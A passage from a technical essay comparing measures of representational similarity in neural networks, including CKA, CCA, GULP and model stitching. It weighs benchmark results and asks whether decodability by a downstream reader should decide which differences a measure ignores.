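The best λ therefore changed from test to test, roughly in line with the older results, in which CKA did best when layers varied and PWCCA did best on the misleading pairs. GULP behaves like CKA when λ is large and like CCA when λ is small. This pattern suggests that the layers of BERT differ mainly in their strong features, while weak features account for more of the differences between the fine-tuned models on misleading pairs.

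It is less clear that GULP is a better predictor than CKA. If researchers choose λ after seeing the results, they can pick the best of several GULP results but have only one for CKA. A fair comparison would fix λ beforehand or choose it on one set of networks and test it on another.

### A benchmark with 24 measures

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared 24 similarity measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data in which links connect items, such as papers that cite each other). In two of their six tests, which resemble those of Ding and colleagues, they trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds and correlated each pair's similarity with its difference in accuracy or in individual outputs.

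The other four tests use models whose similarities the researchers arranged in advance. In one, some groups of models learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In another, the training data contained a shortcut, such as a coloured dot that revealed an image's class, and the shortcut was more reliable for some groups than for others. In a third, the amount of noise or other alteration in the training data differed between groups. In all three, a good measure should give higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. The last test compares layers within a network, on the assumption that nearby layers are more alike than distant ones.

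The table gives results for ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. The accuracy, output and layer columns are rank correlations. The other columns show how well each measure separated the groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score about 0.29 on average with three groups of five models.

| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered data | Layer order |
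|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| GULP, λ = 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

A measure can evidently separate models trained very differently and still fail to predict which similarly trained models will behave differently. The correlations in the first two columns are also uncertain, because the 45 pairs come from only ten models.

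Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Measures based on CCA did worse overall than those based on alignment or on similarities between inputs. The best measure for images, which few researchers use, was the Jaccard overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations.

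GULP did not stand out in the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, but they ran it only at λ = 0. Without a penalty, GULP measures the same thing as the mean squared CCA score for layers of equal width, so the benchmark shows little about the ridge version that Boix-Adserà and colleagues recommend. Sampling error is also worst at λ = 0. The film-review dataset used for the language tests has 872 validation sentences, and BERT has 768 units. Two networks of that width with unrelated Gaussian activations would have an expected CCA score of 768/871, or 0.88.

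The full results in the *ReSi* preprint (2024) partly support this explanation. For BERT on film reviews, the correlation with output differences was −0.30 for GULP and 0.48 for CKA. On a dataset of sentence pairs with more than ten times as many validation examples, it was 0.35 for GULP and 0.30 for CKA. But for ALBERT, a variant of BERT, GULP's correlation on the larger dataset was only −0.10, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation.

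The preprint also covers SmolLM2, a text-generating model with 1.7 billion parameters that is closer in design to current language models, though much smaller. The best measure for it depended on the dataset. On film reviews, the correlation with output differences was 0.52 for CKA, 0.36 for Procrustes distance and 0.34 for linear regression from one representation to the other. On sentence pairs, it was 0.08 for CKA, 0.39 for Procrustes distance and 0.62 for linear regression. The benchmark's general advice to prefer CKA or the related distance correlation for language models is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

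The benchmark includes Procrustes distance both with and without first scaling each representation to the same overall size. The unscaled version was much better at separating BERT models by whether they had been trained on film reviews with correct or random labels (0.86 against 0.49), so these models apparently differ partly in the overall size of their activations. GULP always removes differences in overall size, whatever the value of λ. This is harmless if a downstream system rescales its inputs, but a fixed circuit would respond differently to activations of a different size.

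A more informative test of decoding distances would set the ridge penalty λ in advance from the number of labels available to fit the readout, use real targets, and compare predictions input by input. The face-age experiment meets the last two conditions, but for only one target. Klabunde and colleagues have released all their models, so anyone could rerun the benchmark's output test with ridge penalties above zero and enough inputs to keep sampling error small.

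## Whether decodability should decide the invariance

The best measure changes with the task and the type of network, so benchmarks cannot settle which differences between representations a measure should ignore. The argument from principle for the decoding approach is that a representation matters because of what the rest of the system does with it. The next stage, whether a layer or a brain area, receives the activations through weighted connections, so each of its units responds to a weighted sum of them. If the same weighted sums are available from two representations and equally easy to form, the representations are equivalent for the next stage, and a measure should treat them as the same.

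Harvey and colleagues state the premise behind this argument, that whatever a linear readout can decode from a system is readily accessible to the layers or brain regions immediately downstream. They cite *Peeling the onion of brain representations*, a 2019 review by Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, for the view that the geometry of activations can then reveal something about function. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025), which Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen co-wrote, adds that the distances between activation patterns determine how well a downstream area could decode the stimulus. This is exact for ridge readouts, because the distances determine the inner products between centred activation vectors, which in turn determine the prediction matrix K.

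The next stage only needs to start with a linear step. If least squares makes the same predictions from X and Y for every target, then Y = XA for some matrix A. A network that starts by multiplying Y by weights W can therefore take X instead, with weights AW, and every later activation stays the same, however many nonlinear layers follow. If the two representations also agree for a ridge readout, A can be a rotation or reflection, so the new weights are no larger than the old ones. This argument applies only to representations at distance zero. When the distances are not zero, a nonlinear reader can rank them in a different order than a linear reader does, as the Gaussian-kernel reader does when it gives a small distance between representations 1 and 3.

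People judged sources of information by their value to the user long before they compared neural networks. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell ranked experiments by what decision-makers could gain from them. One experiment is at least as informative as a second if every decision-maker, whatever their aims, can do at least as well with the results of the first. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when randomly scrambling the results of the first experiment can simulate the second.

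Ridge readers allow a similar ranking. The lowest value that the ridge objective can reach for a target z is

zᵀ(I − K_X)z/M

so X serves every target at least as well as Y exactly when K_X − K_Y has no negative eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, none of the three example representations dominates another. Representation 1 is better than representation 2 for colour and worse for shape, for instance. Most pairs of real networks are probably unranked in the same way, so the ranking cannot replace a distance.

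### Usable information

Blackwell's decision-makers can process the results in any way they like. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) limits what the user can compute. Its example is an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

They describe the user by a predictive family V. Each member f of the family turns an observation x, or no observation (∅), into a probability distribution over the target. The family must also let the user ignore the observation: any distribution that a member can output must be available whatever the observation is, and without one. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected surprise that any member can achieve:

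H_V(z | X) = min E[−log f\[x\](z)], over all f in V

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the user gets to see the representation:

I_V(X → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of variance ½, it equals the variance of the target times R², the share of the variance that linear regression explains. In the running example, representations 1 and 2 then each provide 1 unit of information about colour, 1 about shape and none about r. If we also exclude readouts whose weight vector is longer than 1, the information about colour barely changes for representation 1 (0.997) but drops to 0.53 for representation 2, because its weak colour unit needs a weight of 3.16.

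Processing can increase usable information but never Shannon information. A layer that multiplied the two units of representation 1 would raise the linearly usable information about r from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues see such gains in usable information as the reason to learn representations, since no function of an image's pixels contains more Shannon information about its label than the pixels do.

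Two representations can provide equal amounts of usable information without being interchangeable, just as two readouts can be equally accurate but make different predictions. For the earlier target (q + r)/√2, least squares explains half the variance from either representation 1 or representation 3 alone, but all of it from both together. Almudévar and Ortega therefore use a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much one representation adds when the other is already available. They count two representations as similar for a task only if this gain is zero in both directions. In this example, it is 0.5 in both directions.

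The theory makes the argument from the reader precise but does not specify V. Decodability therefore cannot decide the invariance without an independent account of what the reader can do.

### Information that no later stage uses

A feature that an experimenter can decode may not affect what the system does. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that successful decoding is weak evidence about what a brain region represents, because the brain may not use the information the decoder finds. Cao (2022), in *Putting Representations to Use*, likewise ties what a state represents to how the rest of the system uses it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, make the same point about brain recordings, and add that different individuals or species may use the same decodable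 information in different ways.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. One can also add a unit with outgoing weights of zero to a network. The unit can carry any feature that its incoming weights can compute, and a probe will find that feature even though the network's output does not depend on it.

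This objection applies to only half of the argument. If the next stage belongs to the chosen family of readers and none of them can detect a difference, the next stage cannot be using it, so a measure can safely ignore it. The reverse does not follow, because a difference that some reader could detect may have no effect on the actual next stage. Decodability therefore justifies a measure's invariances better than it justifies the sizes of its distances.

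The distance between two representations can be much larger or much smaller than the difference in how the networks use them. Suppose two networks both have representation 1, but the first goes on to output colour and the second shape. Any measure applied to this layer gives a distance of zero. Applying GULP to the weighted sums that each network's next layer takes, p and q, gives a distance of 1.29 at λ = 0.1. In an artificial network the weights of the next layer are known, so this comparison takes almost no extra computation. In a brain they are usually unknown, which is one reason neuroscientists rely on decoding.

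### Stitching one network to another

A newly fitted regression is also an odd model of the next stage of a trained network, which already exists and has fixed weights. But comparing representations through a readout with fixed weights would be too strict. If the two units of representation 1 were swapped, a readout that had been decoding colour would decode shape instead, so the comparison would have no invariances, not even to the order of the units.

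Model stitching is a compromise, because it trains only the layer s that joins the two networks. If r is the representation from one network, A_late is the later layers of the other network, A, and L is the loss, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* defines the stitching penalty as

min L(A_late ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A), over all s in the allowed family

A penalty of zero or less means that r can replace A's own early layers without loss. A negative penalty means that r is better than the layers it replaced, which a symmetric distance cannot show. The penalty is in the units of the task, so 3 percentage points of error is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

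The experiments mostly used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched together with at most 3 points of extra error, even though their CKA was sometimes close to 0. ImageNet networks trained with and without labels could be stitched together with at most 5 points of extra error, while their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Early layers trained on more data, or for longer, improved weaker networks when stitched into them. Stitching in an untrained network greatly increased the error, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task by itself.

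Stitching disagrees with CKA partly because a stitching layer can discard activations that the task does not need. If representation 1 gains a third unit that carries r with a variance of 1, its CKA with the original falls to 0.67. A linear stitching layer can give the new unit a weight of zero, so the stitching penalty is zero. This is right if r is useless to the receiving network, though a different receiving network might need it.

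Almudévar and Ortega connect stitching to usable information. If the predictive family consists of the receiving network's fixed head, with or without a stitching layer in front, then the extra cross-entropy loss after stitching equals the usable information about the task that the receiver's representation has and the sender's lacks. They also explain why two representations should count as similar only if stitching works in both directions. A network's own layer is a perfect stitch from its input to its output, but if the layer discards information, no stitch can recover the input from the output.

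At the last hidden layer, however, the fixed reader turns out to impose no constraint at all. Suppose that the receiving network's output weights form a matrix U with independent columns, so that some matrix U⁺ satisfies U⁺U = I. For any new readout weights W, the stitching layer S = WU⁺ gives

XSU = XWU⁺U = XW

An unrestricted linear stitch into a linear head can produce the same predictions as a newly trained linear readout. The receiving network's weights matter only if its remaining layers are nonlinear or the stitching layer is restricted, for example to rotations.

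The difficulty remains with nonlinear layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that for small ResNets, stitching a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another could still give high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from the receiving network's usual ones but happen to lead to similar results. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) went further in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitching together networks with very different biases and networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers.

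Linear independence can explain the result with noise. Suppose the sender produces a random vector for each class plus a little variation. If the sender has more units than there are classes, these vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear stitching layer can then map each vector to the receiver's average activation for that class, and the receiver will usually give the right answer. This requires no information about the images beyond their class labels.

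The same can happen with real features. If a dataset contains only red squares and blue circles, a network that encodes only colour stitches perfectly into one that classifies shapes. Once the dataset also includes blue squares and red circles, the stitched network is right only half the time. Successful stitching shows that one representation can replace another for a given task on given inputs, but the two may still carry different information, and Almudévar and Ortega's definition allows this.

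Researchers can make the test stricter by changing what the stitching layer has to match. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls training the layer on the correct labels or on the receiver's own outputs "overly forgiving", because the layer can exploit irregularities in how the receiver makes decisions. Matching the receiver's activations at the stitch can be too strict, because it also penalises errors that later layers would ignore. The paper proposes matching the receiver's activations from the stitching layer up to the penultimate layer. A difference then counts in proportion to how much it disturbs the receiver's internal processing, which is closer to what the argument from the reader requires.

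*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that kernel alignment, the family of similarity scores that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. Such a bound would be consistent with the experiments, in which stitching often succeeds when CKA is low.

### When the reader is a softmax layer

Most classifiers and language models end in a softmax layer, so the reader of the last hidden layer is known exactly. It gives each class y a vector g_y of output weights and assigns it a probability proportional to exp(x·g_y), where x is the activation vector. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of class y and a reference class 0 is then

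x·(g_y − g_0)

Suppose that two networks of equal width assign the same probabilities to every class for every input. Their log ratios must also agree. Choose as many classes as there are units, and put the differences g_y − g_0 into the columns of a matrix D for the first network and E for the second. Then XD = YE. If D and E are invertible,

X = YED⁻¹

so an invertible linear map relates the two representations. This is the strongest case for ignoring all such maps, as CCA does. The softmax layer does not charge for weights, and each network comes with output weights that suit its own representation.

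The result requires at least one more class than there are units. A language model usually meets this requirement, since it has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand units. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 units does not, because its probabilities fix only nine log ratios per input. Two such networks could produce identical outputs and still differ along 503 directions.

Real networks agree only approximately, which implies much less than exact agreement would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having similar representations. So two models can both be close to the best possible fit to the data and still be far from linearly related.

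A classifier with three classes and two units shows how this can happen. Suppose that both networks give each image's correct class a probability of 0.998, one wrong class 0.001999 and the other 0.000001, but the two wrong classes' probabilities are swapped between the networks for a random half of the images. The divergence on those images is 0.015 nats, so the average over all images is below 0.008. But the log ratios between the correct class and the two wrong ones are 6.2 and 13.8, and these are swapped too. With two units, the log ratios determine the activations up to a linear map, so the representations differ greatly within each class. No linear map can predict from one network which wrong class has the higher probability in the other.

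The swap hardly affects the Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence weights each log ratio by a tiny probability. Nielsen and colleagues define a different distance between distributions for which closeness does imply similar representations, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves a related guarantee for distances between logits. Whether the swap should count depends on how the outputs are used. A user who only sees the most likely class will never notice it, but it will change what a smaller network learns if that network is trained to copy the full set of log probabilities.

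### The same readouts from different units

Rotating a representation leaves every ridge prediction unchanged, but the 45-degree rotation of representation 1 mixes colour and shape in both units. If the first unit of the original fails, no linear readout can recover any of the variance in colour, whereas a refitted least-squares readout still recovers 90% of that variance if either unit of the rotated version fails. This difference matters to anyone who wants to predict the effects of damage or edit a network by changing single units.

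*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* tests this kind of difference in trained networks. Bertram and co-workers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared layers of 800 units. In some networks they added a second loss, which pulled together the responses of units that preferred the same digit and pushed apart the responses of units that preferred different digits. This turned broadly tuned units into groups that were each selective for a single digit. They trained 20 networks of each kind from different random seeds and compared their responses to 50 test images of each digit.

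They describe how a population is organised by representing each unit as a point whose position reflects its responses, and call the cloud of points an encoding manifold. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the distances between units in one network with those in another, under the best matching of the two clouds. They convert it to a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

| | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
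|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units used for different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences are statistically significant for three of the five scores, but not for CKA or Procrustes R². The scores stay constant only up to a point. In a sweep that compared networks with a baseline, multiplying the weight of the second loss by five lowered CKA from 0.982 to 0.936.

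This is good evidence that readout agreement does not determine how units divide up the work, but weaker evidence that the hidden difference matters for behaviour. The effect on blurred digits is significant when averaged over the strongest levels of blur, but not at any single level. The specialist networks were also slightly less accurate on clean digits (98.3% against 98.6%). The second loss changed both the sharpness of the units' tuning and the connections between units, so the experiment cannot show that the units' grouping alone caused the effect, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The networks were compared only on clean digits, so a defender of decoding distances could reasonably ask for a comparison that includes blurred digits before concluding that readouts miss the difference.

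The paper also selects about 100 neurons from each of several brain recordings, either spreading them evenly over the encoding manifold or concentrating them in ten tight groups. In the retina recording, which has 1,139 neurons, the spread selection had a CKA of 0.97 with the full population, and the concentrated selection had 0.98. A small, unrepresentative sample can therefore support nearly the same readouts as the whole population. This is unsurprising if many neurons carry overlapping signals, but it means that a high CKA doesn't reliably show which cells are present.

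Agreement can also depend on the inputs. Dujmović and colleagues built two systems that transform the same two-dimensional inputs. In one, the similarity between two inputs depends on the distance between them, and in the other it depends on the angle. The two tables of similarities were highly correlated for birds and bicycles, which were placed so that distance and angle gave similar patterns, but the correlation was low for dogs and aeroplanes, which were placed differently. The readouts from the two systems do resemble each other on the first set of inputs, but this does not show that the systems compute the same thing.

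### The same function from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, ask how far a network's function constrains its hidden layer. They analyse networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where an input u produces hidden activations h = W₁u and output W₂h. As before, the output weights can undo any invertible map Q of the hidden activations. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the output does not use. Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. In one demonstration, the activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly.

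Results from Braun and colleagues suggest that linear prediction is weak evidence of shared function. They moved networks at random among the perfect solutions to a task, and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The score depended mainly on what kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Hidden layers that also carried irrelevant information predicted others well, even across different functions. Hidden layers with only the information the task needed could not predict those with the extra information, even when both networks computed the same function.

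A linear readout trained on the starting representation soon failed as the representation drifted, although the network's output never changed. Refitting the readout would have restored its accuracy, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Two such networks with the same function must therefore agree under least squares when the targets are their own outputs. They can differ on all other targets, and in how strongly they encode each feature.

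This freedom shrinks if the weights are noisy. Noise in the readout weights multiplies the hidden activations, so the damage grows with their total squared size. Noise in the input weights passes through the readout, so the damage grows with the squared length of the readout weights. Braun and colleagues prove that the expected loss from both is, up to constants, the sum of these two quantities. For a feature that the output needs with amplitude c and the hidden layer carries with variance v, the readout weight is c/√v. With noise levels at which the two terms count equally, the cost is

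v + c²/v

which is lowest at v = c. A network whose outputs are 0.9·p and 0.1·q is therefore most robust when its hidden variances are 0.9 and 0.1, as in representation 1. If the outputs are 0.1·p and 0.9·q, the best choice is representation 2.

Under this pressure, the strength of a feature reflects how much the output depends on it, and only rotations and reflections remain free. A measure that ignored every invertible linear map would then discard evidence about function. Without the pressure, either representation could serve either function, and the strengths would mean little. Input noise does not favor one solution over another, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Good performance on new data does not single out one representation either.

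Simulations with nonlinear networks support the same conclusion. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then changed the hidden layers without changing the outputs, for example by rescaling units or by adding units with outgoing weights of zero. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights became noisy. Duplicating units did less harm, because averaging over copies cancels some of the noise.

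These results show which solutions exist, and the analysis deliberately leaves out how networks find them. Gradient descent seems to favour solutions with small weights, and the digit networks, which started from small weights, developed compact, task-specific representations before Braun and colleagues altered them. Function and representation may therefore be less separate in ordinary trained networks than in theory. But that depends on how the networks were trained, and we can't check it using a similarity score computed from activations alone.

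### Matching the measure to the claim

The objections are easier to weigh if we separate three questions about a layer: what a later stage could read from it, what the actual later stage reads, and how the layer's units encode information. Decodability is the right standard for the first question. It gives a necessary condition for the second, because a stage cannot use information it cannot read, but we can learn almost nothing about the third from it.

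| Question | What to compare | Two networks that differ only on this question |
|---|---|---|
| What could a later stage read? | The best readouts from each layer, using GULP, CCA or CKA according to the reader | Representations 1 and 3, if both networks output only colour |
| What does the later stage read? | The weighted sums that the next layer takes, or the effect on the output of removing a feature | Representation 1 with an output for colour, and representation 1 with an output for shape |
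| How do the units encode it? | The responses of single units, by matching units or with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance | Representation 1 and its 45-degree rotation, with output weights rotated to match |

Stitching falls between the first two questions. The receiving layers come from an actual network, but the trained layer in front of them can adapt the activations to suit those layers, and at the last hidden layer it can do so completely.

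Someone choosing a pretrained network as a source of features for new linear classifiers only needs to know what those classifiers can decode, so readout agreement under a suitable penalty is enough. But the claim that two networks share a representation often means more. To explain why the networks behave alike, one also has to show that both use the shared features, for instance by removing a feature from each and checking that their outputs change in the same way. To transfer an edit from one network's units to the other's, the units have to correspond. And if the claim is meant to hold for new kinds of input, the comparison has to include them, since two networks can agree on birds and bicycles but disagree on dogs and aeroplanes.
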